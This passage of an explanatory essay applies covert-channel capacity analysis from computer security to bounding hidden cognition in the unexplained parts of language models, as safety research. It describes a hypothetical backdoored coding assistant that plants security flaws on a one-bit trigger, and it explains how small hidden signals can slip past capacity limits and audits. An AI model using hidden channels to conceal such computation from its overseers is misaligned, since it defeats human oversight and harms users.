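# Bounding the capacity for hidden cognition in the unexplained parts of a model

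## The unexplained part of a network and what a bound on it would say

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. Its methods explain only part of what a network does. If a model pursued an aim that its developers did not know about, the computation behind that aim could be in the unexplained part, and even a good explanation of the rest would not reveal it. Researchers can try to explain more of the network, or they can try to show that whatever remains unexplained is too small or too weak to hold anything dangerous.

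Computer-security evaluators have long reasoned about leaks in this way. They can rarely close every path by which a program might pass on secrets, so they estimate the highest rate at which the remaining paths could carry information and compare it with an official threshold. Interpretability has no settled equivalent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name as a promising direction a theory that would put an upper bound on how far a model's computation can differ from that of the simpler network researchers use to interpret it. Their reason is that the original model may contain a deception mechanism even if analysts search the simpler network and find none.

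### Weights, activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Two kinds of component update these vectors. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of simple units called neurons, transform each vector separately.

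Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream does no processing of its own; the layers communicate through it. It has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

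Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. In practice, researchers mostly look for directions. The further a vector points in the "French text" direction, for example, the more strongly the model represents French text. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it also stored the others in overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Because of this overlap, called superposition, nobody can list a network's features simply by listing its neurons.

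A complete list of a network's features would be valuable for safety because an analyst could then make claims about all of them, including ones nobody had thought to look for. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts weaker claims about features as probably true but rejects the strong version, which an exhaustive check would depend on. If the essay is right, even a very large dictionary of features may leave part of the network unexplained.

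### What an explanation leaves over

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewriting is imperfect. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the error as the original minus the reconstruction:

error(x) = x − SAE(x).

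If a model's activation is (3.0, 1.0) and an autoencoder's features add up to (2.8, 1.1), the error is (0.2, −0.1). This error is an example of an unexplained residual, the part of a network's activations, weights or behaviour that a given explanation does not account for. It is different from the residual stream, which in this example is the whole vector (3.0, 1.0). The unexplained residual depends on the explanation as well as the model, so it changes when the analyst trains a better autoencoder. It is substantial in current models.

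Hidden cognition is the narrower idea of computation that serves a goal and influences outputs but does not appear in the analyst's explanation. Much of what is unexplained may not fit this definition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows a simple linear readout of whether any two of its input features are active together, provided that few features are active at once. Nothing in such a layer uses these combinations, so information can be easy to extract from activations without playing any part in what the network does next.

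### Bits, operations and effects

A bound on the unexplained residual could limit the information the residual stores or passes on, measured in bits. It could limit the computation the residual performs, measured in operations or in serial steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. Or it could limit the residual's effect on behaviour, such as how much an output's probability changes when the residual is removed.

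A limit on the information a process passes on, the computation it performs, or its effect on outputs may leave the other two unrestricted. Suppose a coding assistant contains an unexplained process that plants a security flaw whenever the user works for a certain company. The process may weigh hundreds of clues over many layers, then pass a single yes-or-no bit to the layers that write the code. A one-bit limit at that point would restrict neither the computation that produced the bit nor the damage that follows. A limit on computation would miss other cases, since a single lookup step can release a long password stored in the weights. If the analyst measured effect only on prompts from other companies, the limit on effect would be zero even though the process ran on every prompt.

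Theoretical work on transformers already treats information and computation separately. *Think before you speak* (2023), which studies giving language models extra "pause" tokens before they answer, assumes in its appendix that each intermediate vector can hold one token and its position. It makes a separate assumption about operations, whose number depends on the length of the input. Pause tokens increase the number of operations without changing how much information each vector can hold.

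The quantities are somewhat related. *Lost in Transmission* presents a theoretical model in which attention heads have limited bandwidth and certain problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, require a lot of communication. A hidden computation that had to combine facts scattered across a long document would face the same constraint, so a limit on bits would also limit the computation. The limit would not rule out a decision that one layer can make from information already available to it.

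The size of a component is also a poor guide to its influence. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a single direction in the residual stream steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, and they warn that other structures relevant to refusal may remain unidentified.

### Measuring information, from a coin to a vector

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, supplies the measures for bits. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, set them out for security analysts. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome:

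H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the amount by which a received signal Y reduces uncertainty about the sent signal X: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a line that reverses one report in ten at random. The listener still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty after each report, so each report conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. With the lopsided coin on the same line, each report conveys only 0.21 bits.

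Capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can reach by choosing how often to use each symbol. On this line, choosing symbols with a fair coin is best, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per use. Shannon proved that suitable codes can approach the capacity over long messages with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can reliably exceed it. This limit is useful for interpretability because it holds for every code, so an analyst can bound how much information a message carries without being able to read it.

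Activations are continuous numbers, and for these the standard result concerns a signal with added noise. If the signal has average power P (its mean square) and the noise is independent and Gaussian with power N, the capacity per dimension is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

Moskowitz and Kang give Shannon's version for a signal that varies over time, W log(1 + P/N), where W is the bandwidth. Such a signal amounts to 2W separate numbers per unit of time, each contributing ½ log(1 + P/N), so the formulas agree.

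A signal with three times the power of the noise carries 1 bit per dimension. Weak signals carry very little per dimension, but a residual stream has many dimensions. If the unexplained residual had a hundredth of the power of the noise, each dimension would carry about 0.007 bits, and 4,000 dimensions would carry about 29 bits, enough to identify one message among more than 400 million.

### Where the noise comes from

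The formula needs a value for N, and a neural network has no obvious one. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs are discrete, it equals their entropy, whatever the weights. No information is lost because the network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations.

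They addressed this by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. In small handwritten-digit classifiers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the average number of errors, which was 51 compared with 50 without noise. The average rose to 86 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5. Networks trained with a little noise can evidently work without relying on very fine variations, but networks trained without noise may still depend on them.

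There is some evidence that language models have a natural noise floor, a size below which differences in an activation no longer affect later computation. Researchers call this effect an activation plateau. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the residual-stream vector at an early layer, keeping its length the same, and measures the response at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations of typical activations have little effect there. However, the floor varies between activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), moving gradually from one prompt's activations to another's barely changed the output within a region and then changed it sharply at the boundary. Even a very small residual, below the average noise floor, could therefore change the output when an activation lies close to such a boundary.

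The bound also depends heavily on the choice of N. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed certified upper limits on reconstruction error that hold throughout a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases. For a sparse autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with a 768-dimensional stream, the error was typically below 1 in every dimension, though the certified errors grew in later layers. Suppose the residual has power 1 in each dimension. The Gaussian formula then allows 384 bits per token with noise of power 1, and about 2,560 with noise of power 0.01. The certificate covers only the size of the error. Converting that size into bits requires a noise level, and converting it into an effect on the output requires knowing what the later layers do with the error.

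### Sender, receiver and channel

Moskowitz and Kang describe a covert channel as a communication channel that exists in a computer system contrary to its design. One of their examples is a payroll database in which a secret program handles pay and an ordinary one handles employee records. The secret program must not send anything to the ordinary one. But the ordinary program waits for an acknowledgement that its request went through, and the secret program can vary how long that acknowledgement takes. A short delay can stand for 0 and a long one for 1.

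In a transformer, the earlier layers correspond to the secret program and the later layers to the ordinary one. The unexplained residual corresponds to the delay, because both are variation in a legitimate medium that the official account of the system leaves out. Layers do communicate in roughly this way. According to *Talking Heads*, earlier layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions, so a working channel can be small.

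The comparison is weakest where it depends on a security policy. The payroll system had a rule before anyone looked for leaks. In a network, every layer is supposed to pass information to later layers, and nobody has specified which information is allowed. Analysts have to use "explained" as a substitute for "permitted", and it is a poor one because the residual contains plenty of harmless content and an explained feature can carry more information than its label suggests. For example, a model could in principle vary the strength of a feature labeled "legal text" between 3.1 and 3.2 to signal something unrelated, and the label would be equally true of both values.

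The labels are also unstable. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest autoencoder features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only 27% of the features in either set appeared in both. Some of that change may reflect the model's own sensitivity to wording, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of such paraphrases.

Another difference from the security auditor is that an interpretability researcher with access to the model can see the whole channel. They can print every weight and activation, delete the residual, and run the model again to see what changes. Their problem is more like reading an intercepted message in an unknown cipher. Capacity limits are useful here because they apply to every cipher, but for the same reason they cannot distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one.

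### What a useful bound needs

A true bound is easy to state but may be too loose to be useful. Computers commonly store each activation value in 16 bits, so a stream of 4,000 dimensions can carry at most 64,000 bits per token, which is enough for almost any plan. To support a claim about safety, a bound needs a defined interface, a count of everything that crosses it, and a threshold below which harm is implausible.

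The interface is a boundary that every influence from one side to the other has to cross. The residual stream is the natural candidate because, according to a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. A cut between two layers has to include every token's vector, because later attention heads read from all of them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 29 bits in the earlier example become 29,000. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes input, so over a long task information can also travel from late layers back to early ones.

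The count has to cover the unexplained residual and any variation within explained features that their labels leave open. It also has to come with some account of what the later layers can already do, because one bit can set off a procedure stored entirely in their weights. Counting neurons does not give a safe upper bound on the number of such procedures. Hänni and colleagues built a network that computes whether each pair among m features is active together, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as m to the power 2/3, compared with m squared for one neuron per pair. Their construction assumes that features are either on or off and that few are active at once, and the saving holds for large m.

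The threshold is the hardest to supply because it depends on the harm. Copying a random 256-bit encryption key through a channel takes 256 bits by any method, so an analyst worried only about that can set a limit with some confidence. But planting a flaw in one company's code took a single bit in the earlier example, and a capacity estimate for a large model is unlikely to be below that. For harms of this kind, the threshold would have to be based on the computation needed to make the decision, or on the effect of acting on it.

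## Covert-channel limits in the US Orange Book, 1985 to 1993

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer could give private data to someone else's program and be sure that the program could not pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data in an obvious way, by saving it in a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, it could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive, although a strict format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program running at the same time could detect as changes in the machine's speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through using any nonzero effect, however small.

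Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths like the last one, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Later writers extended the term to hidden uses of storage. Lampson proposed that the customer should dictate everything the program puts into such channels, and that the operating system should enforce this by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Enforcement could take a lot of resources, so he mentioned bounding the capacity of the channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

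### What developers had to do

The US Department of Defense built this alternative into its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, which it first published in 1983 and adopted as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The criteria graded computer systems from division D up to division A. The main concern was systems that held information at several levels of secrecy at once, where a program working with secret files was not supposed to pass anything to a program at a lower level.

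The program suspected of using a covert channel was usually a Trojan horse, which has a useful visible function and a hidden one. Covert channels matter because a user with a low clearance can plant a program that runs at a higher level and sends information back down. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, malicious users with a high clearance don't need covert channels to compromise secret data.

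The Orange Book's covert-channel requirements began at class B2. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written primarily by Virgil Gligor for the National Computer Security Center, explains them. Developers of a B2 system had to search thoroughly for storage channels, in which one program changes something the system stores and another reads it. They had to determine the maximum bandwidth of each channel they found, by measurement or by an engineering estimate. The system had to be able to record events that might be used to exploit these channels. Developers also had to document their analysis, including any trade-offs, and test whether their countermeasures worked.

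Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, in which one program varies its use of a shared resource and another detects the change in response time. Class A1 required formal methods. Gligor saw no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels and kept the distinction only for consistency with the Orange Book.

One of Gligor's examples of a storage channel relies on the Unix convention that a directory can't be deleted while it contains files. A low-level program can try to delete a directory whose contents it has no permission to see, and the attempt succeeds only if the directory is empty. A high-level program can therefore send it one bit by creating or removing a file, without either program reading anything that the access rules forbid.

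The security policy determines whether such a path counts as covert. Gligor noted that the same path may be illegal under a policy that separates two programs completely and legal under one that lets information flow upward. He also considered covert channels irrelevant to systems in which users decide who may read their files, because a Trojan horse there can hand the files over directly. Explained features that carry more information than their labels suggest would undermine a limit on the unexplained residual in the same way.

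### Searching for channels

A common method of searching for covert channels was the shared resource matrix, which Richard Kemmerer proposed in 1983. The analyst draws a table with the system's operations as rows and the attributes of shared resources, such as whether a file is locked, as columns. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it, then adds indirect reads. An operation that reads attribute x also indirectly reads attribute y if the system sets x according to y.

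A column that contains both an R and an M may be a channel if the reader is not allowed to receive information from the program making the change. The analyst dismisses the case if a legal path already connects the two programs, if the reader could learn nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same program. For each case that remains, the analyst looks for a realistic sequence of operations that would send a message.

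The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the system's description. The National Computer Security Center reported a comparison on Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. Analysts used the reference manuals to fill in a matrix for three variables, then compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. Working from the manuals, they had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

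Methods that worked directly on formal specifications or code tended to report channels that did not exist. Syntactic flow analysis, for example, treats the statement a := b as a flow of information from b to a, so it requires a's secrecy level to be at least as high as b's. A tool generates these conditions for the whole program and reports every one it cannot prove. When analysts applied this method to SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, 68 conditions remained unproven, and only 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false. The method produces false alarms because it ignores security checks that would stop the flow when the program runs.

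Analysts working from formal specifications could also miss channels, since the specifications often left out code for debugging, auditing and performance monitoring. Examining the source code gave better results, but it took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix, and analysts still had to work out by hand which potential channels anyone could use.

Evaluators could limit only the channels that somebody had found. Lampson had already doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A cut through a transformer's residual stream avoids this problem, since every message from earlier layers to later ones has to cross it.

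### Millen's method for calculating capacity

A channel's rate is easy to calculate if every symbol takes the same time to send, but in most covert channels some symbols take longer than others. Jonathan Millen, a computer scientist at the MITRE Corporation, developed a method of counting how many different messages fit into a given time.

Suppose a sender has a short symbol that lasts 1 tick and a long one that lasts 2. Let N(t) be the number of messages that last exactly t ticks. Each message begins with a short symbol, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a long one, which leaves t − 2:

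N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2).

There is one message of 1 tick, and there are two of 2 ticks, three of 3 ticks, five of 4 ticks and so on. Over long periods the number grows in proportion to xᵗ for some x. Substituting xᵗ into the equation and dividing by it gives

x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1,

which has the positive solution x = 1.618. Choosing one of N messages conveys log₂ N bits, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.69 bits per tick. A sender who used both symbols equally often would need 1.5 ticks per bit on average and would reach only 0.67 bits per tick. The best code uses the short symbol about 62% of the time.

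The National Computer Security Center applied the method to the inode table of Secure Xenix, a list of limited size that tracks files in use. When the table is full, no other file can be opened. The sender fills or frees the last place, and the receiver then tries to open a file, reading a failure as 1 and a success as 0. On an IBM PS/2 Model 80, opening a file took 12 milliseconds whether or not it succeeded, closing one took 0.2, and switching between programs took 3. Each bit requires two switches, which add 6 milliseconds to the steps listed in this table.

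| Inode table before the bit | Bit sent | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Failed open | 18.0 ms |
| Full | 0 | Close, open, close | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Open, close | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Open, failed open | 30.0 ms |

The time for each bit depends on the one before, so the calculation needs two counts. Let F(t) be the number of messages of length t that start with a full table, and E(t) the number that start with a free place:

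F(t) = F(t−18) + E(t−18.4)

E(t) = E(t−18.2) + F(t−30).

If both counts grow in proportion to xᵗ, the two equations are consistent only when

(1 − x⁻¹⁸)(1 − x⁻¹⁸·²) = x⁻⁴⁸·⁴.

The largest solution is x ≈ 1.033564 per millisecond. Its base-2 logarithm gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second.

There was also an informal formula, which divided one bit by the average time of the four transitions. Here the average is 21.15 milliseconds, so the formula gives 47.28 bits per second. The results are close because three of the four times are nearly equal.

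In the directory channel described earlier, a failed deletion took about 3 seconds, so a 1 took more than six times as long to send as a 0. The informal formula gives 0.57 bits per second. The Center printed 0.512 for Millen's method, which cannot be right, because that method gives the maximum rate over all codes and the informal formula gives the rate of one particular code. Solving the Center's equation gives 0.744, about 30% more than the informal estimate, because an efficient sender would choose a code with many 0s and few 1s. The Center warned that the two methods could also give different results once developers had added delays to some operations and not to others.

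### Deliberately pessimistic assumptions

The Center wanted estimates to err on the high side. Developers had to assume that the channel had no noise, that no other programs were running, and that sender and receiver needed no time to synchronize. They also had to use the fastest suitable operations and the shortest switching time they could measure. Other programs could reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but nobody could rely on the machine being busy.

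Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), used a small example to demonstrate how much depends on the other users. Several users share a switch with two positions. Anyone can flip it, and the receiver can see its position. If nobody but the sender touches the switch, each look can convey 1 bit. If the others are equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times between looks, the receiver learns nothing. In general the capacity is

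C = 1 − H(q) bits per look,

where q is the probability that the others make an even number of flips and H(q) is the entropy of an event with that probability. For q = 0.9 the capacity is 0.53 bits, the same as for the noisy line in the previous section.

The rules for evaluators amount to setting q to 1. A cautious analyst of a neural network would likewise assume little noise and accept a higher bound.

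The Orange Book neither required nor recommended that developers account for aggregation, the use of several channels together, although the Center advised them to do so in 1993. Senders can operate different channels in parallel on different processors, so their rates add up. They can also set several variables before handing control to the receiver, which reduces the time spent switching. Thirty independent channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be below a limit of 1 bit per second, but together they could leak up to 27 bits per second.

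Rates are also a poor way to measure channels that pass on a fixed amount of data and then disappear. The Center considered these transient channels a real threat only if they could leak a large volume of data. But a short message can be damaging too, which is one reason capacity alone is a misleading measure of the threat.

### The thresholds and their basis

In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, the Department of Defense classed covert-channel rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. The Department thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced output.

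The department considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings because many were deeply rooted in the system's design and slowing them further could cost a lot. Auditing would not harm performance, so the department set a lower threshold for it, asking for the ability to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

None of these reasons concerns what an adversary could do with the information. A channel at 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits in a day, or about 10,800 characters of plain text. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center conceded that the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". It argued that suitable limits depend on how an organization uses its system, so designers and evaluators could not set them in advance. Channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 machine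 that held only Secret and Top Secret data and could not leak below the Secret level, but unacceptable on an A1 machine with a wider range of users and data.

In one example, an organization processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 8-bit pixels, or about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak an image in roughly 200 seconds, or up to 18 images in an hour. This is less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would likely detect a channel that operated for so long. The Center concluded that even this rate, 100 times the rate the Orange Book classed as high, posed a negligible threat here. The conclusion assumes that no small group of images is especially valuable.

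The other example is a 64-bit encryption key used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, too slow to require auditing under the Orange Book, would leak the key in less than 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking the whole key would take almost nine hours.

The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million, and the lower one may still be too high. At 0.002 bits per second, about 58 of the 64 bits would leak by the end of the session. An adversary who received them could find the key by trying fewer than a hundred possibilities.

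In both cases the Center could reason from the size of the secret and how long it needed protection, but an analyst looking for hidden cognition usually knows neither.

### Closing, slowing and auditing channels

The Center's first recommendation was to eliminate channels where possible. For example, if programs at different levels compete for the same memory, developers can give each level a fixed share so that one level cannot exhaust another's. However, memory may then sit unused at one level while another runs short. Some channels are part of how a system behaves towards its users. Allowing Unix to delete directories that contain files would close the directory channel, but it could break programs that rely on the existing rule.

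Developers could slow the remaining channels with delays or noise. Delays work best in operations that report an error when a resource runs out, because such errors are rare in normal use but someone exploiting the channel has to trigger them constantly. Another simple measure is to number processes (running programs) at random. Many systems numbered them in sequence, so a receiver could start two processes and check whether the sender had started one in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, which random numbering could reduce to almost nothing.

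Timing channels depend on a reliable clock. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner suggested in 1975 that each program should see only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. He doubted that this was feasible because users can also tell time from outside the system, and he thought closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu introduced "fuzzy time", which randomizes the relation between virtual and real time so that a receiver cannot measure delays precisely. On a VAX computer this reduced performance by 5 to 6%, less than Lipner had feared, but fuzzy time only slows timing channels and does not close them.

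The third response was to audit how people used a channel, in the hope of deterring misuse. The Orange Book required only that a system be capable of such auditing, and administrators could leave it switched off. Even with auditing on, a sender could transmit a message through the same operations that programs use for ordinary work, and could encrypt it, so an auditor generally could not recover its content or distinguish it from noise. Auditing was impractical for some hardware timing channels.

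Similarly, an interpretability researcher can delete the unexplained residual or add noise to it, with some loss of performance, or monitor its size.

### Later views and current standards

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen stressed that the limits on leakage rates had only ever been guidelines. He traced the figure of 100 bits per second to the ASR-33 teletype, which had almost disappeared by then. On newer hardware, programs competing for the connection between processor and memory could create channels of thousands of bits per second, which were nearly unavoidable. Even a channel of 1 bit per second could leak a user's most valuable secret, probably a 512-bit encryption key, in less than nine minutes.

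Millen also discussed whether anyone had used covert channels maliciously outside the laboratory. An attacker would have to plant a Trojan horse, have it find and encode sensitive data, and run a receiving program at the same time, without raising an alarm. The cryptographer Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether this had happened, had answered only "Yes", and Millen gave no details of any case.

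Covert-channel analysis survives as control SC-31 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this control, an organization identifies potential storage or timing channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control is not part of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of increasing sensitivity. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions: testing whether channels are exploitable, reducing their maximum bandwidth, and measuring bandwidth in operation. The organization chooses its own bandwidth limit instead of using the Orange Book's numbers.

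In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose rules for protecting advanced AI models against the most capable states. Their preliminary draft does not include SC-31, but it lists only additions and changes to existing standards, and they expect most established controls to apply as well. Under the draft, the computers that hold a model's weights would sit in an isolated network, and hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave it. They intend the cap to prevent theft of the weights even if all detection fails. They do not specify a rate, which would depend on the size of the model and the threat.

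A cap of this kind limits the combined rate of all traffic over the network connection, including traffic through channels nobody has found. It therefore avoids both the search problem and the aggregation gap of the Orange Book, at least for leaks that use the connection. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, it works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate outputs. If the weights took up one terabyte and the cap were a million bits per second, copying them would take about 93 days, but a 256-bit encryption key would get through in less than a millisecond.

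## Two results of 1994 on what a capacity figure leaves out

Capacity describes what a channel can do over a long time, so it can be a poor guide to short messages. In 1994, Moskowitz and Kang gave an extreme example, a zero-capacity channel that delivers short messages perfectly. Later that year, Browne's *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* described a system that leaks even though every channel using only part of its output has zero capacity.

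### A channel with zero capacity

In Moskowitz and Kang's example, the sender transmits a 0 or a 1 at each use, and the receiver always reads it correctly. The first bit takes 1 tick to send, the second 2 ticks, the third 4, and the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. Sending n bits therefore takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

There are 2ⁿ possible messages of n bits, so Millen's method gives a capacity of

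C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 bits per tick.

Yet the channel delivers 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 10 bits take about a second, 20 bits about 17 minutes, and a 64-bit key 585 million years. Zero capacity is a fair description of the channel for someone guarding the key, but not for someone worried about a 10-bit message. Moskowitz and Kang's other example, a channel that transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterward, also has zero capacity.

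Both channels get worse with use. If a channel has no memory and behaves the same way every time, n uses cannot convey more than n times its capacity on average, so a low capacity limits short messages too. The unexplained residual in a language model may not behave the same way at every token. If it carried 100 bits at one token in 100,000 and nothing at the others, its average would be 0.001 bits per token. Any average over a long text can hide a burst in this way, though Moskowitz and Kang did not write about neural networks.

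### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed that evaluators use a second test, which they called the small message criterion, alongside capacity. It specifies the message length in bits, leak time, and fidelity (how accurately the message arrives) that an organization will tolerate. A 10-bit message might be harmless if it takes a week to leak but not if it takes a second. It might also be harmless if enough of its bits are wrong. The organization could tighten the criterion as its data became more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang didn't suggest values for these limits, and the Orange Book's official thresholds covered only rates.

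For a network, an analyst could count time in tokens and define fidelity as how reliably later layers respond to the message. To choose the message length, the analyst would need evidence on how few bits can change a model's behaviour.

Fidelity needs care because an average can hide a complete leak. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) discusses an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which a system reveals its whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a 64-bit key, an attacker who sees the output has a one-in-eight chance of learning it, yet the mutual information is only 8 bits, which suggests that 56 bits of uncertainty still protect the key. Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. That chance rises from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about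 2⁻³, so the leak is 61 bits. This measure seems better suited to a hidden process that acts rarely but decisively.

### Small leaks and sustained leaks

Whether a short message matters depends on what the system protects. Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish two kinds of system. A continuous-source system is compromised only if information leaks faster than some rate, for example because the system produces so much data that slowly leaked information is out of date before it is useful. A fixed-source system, such as one protecting an encryption key, is compromised once a certain amount has leaked. The satellite images and session keys in the National Computer Security Center's examples fit this division.

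*Air-Gap Covert Channels* (Carrara, 2016) recommends limiting capacity in continuous-source systems. For fixed-source systems it recommends auditing and the small message criterion, with a measure called steganographic capacity, which is the amount a sender can transmit before an observer's chance of detecting it reaches a chosen level. For several kinds of channel, researchers have proved that this amount grows only with the square root of the number of uses, so a sender who uses the channel 100 times as often can hide only 10 times as much. The total keeps growing, although the rate per use falls toward zero. The observer also needs to know what the channel looks like when nobody is misusing it, and interpretability researchers have no such baseline for the unexplained residual.

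In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Millen complained that formal definitions of security treat leaking even a fraction of a bit as too much, when the practical question is whether someone can set up a recurring channel that yields a large or unbounded amount. Mestel helped answer this question by proving that, in a deterministic system with a finite number of states, the maximum leak grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel calls the first case dangerous and the second safe, because a logarithmic leak gives an attacker relatively little advantage over guessing.

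In one of Mestel's examples, a scheduler lets one user choose when to start and stop using a shared resource, and another user can detect both times. The choice conveys about 19 bits in 1,000 steps and 39 bits in a million. Moskowitz and Kang's channel also leaks logarithmically, at log₂(t + 1) bits in t ticks. Mestel accepts that "safe" will not always be the right word and that the exact amount leaked in a fixed time can matter more. Logarithmic growth would protect a long key, but it would not prevent the one-bit signal that planted a flaw in the earlier coding-assistant example. Hidden cognition of that kind is closer to the fixed-source case.

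### Why practical systems keep their channels

Moskowitz and Kang believed that covert channels could never be completely eliminated from many practical systems, because reliability depends on the same messages that leak information. Other researchers had designed a version of the payroll database that blocks the secret program's acknowledgements and keeps old copies of the employees' hours for the secret program to read. But in that design the ordinary program cannot tell whether its request arrived, and the system may delete an old copy before the secret program reads it.

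Adding noise also interferes with honest use of a system. In another of their examples, a database accepts an update only if every user with a higher clearance votes for it. One of these users can send a 1 to the person requesting the update by voting against it, or a 0 by voting for it. The other 13 each vote against it with probability p, which turns some of the 0s into 1s. Raising p would disrupt the signal but also block more honest updates. By Moskowitz and Kang's model, raising p from 0 to 0.1 reduces the capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest update then needs about 5 attempts on average. At p = 0.2, the capacity is about 0.03 bits per attempt and an honest update needs 28 attempts on average.

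They had a better compromise for acknowledgements, a buffer called the pump. It accepts messages from the ordinary program and acknowledges them itself, after random delays based on the secret program's recent response times. They reported that this made even short covert messages hard to send quickly, without sacrificing performance. Their pessimism about eliminating covert channels was a hypothesis, and Millen later mentioned a design by Proctor and Neumann, never built, for a shared disk server with no covert channels.

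### Three outputs that look like coin tosses

Browne's system has two secret inputs and three public outputs, each 0 or 1. At every tick it reads the inputs and draws the three outputs together from a probability table for those inputs. When the inputs are 0 and 1 (written 01), for example, the outputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 13/72, and the other four combinations each have probability 5/72.

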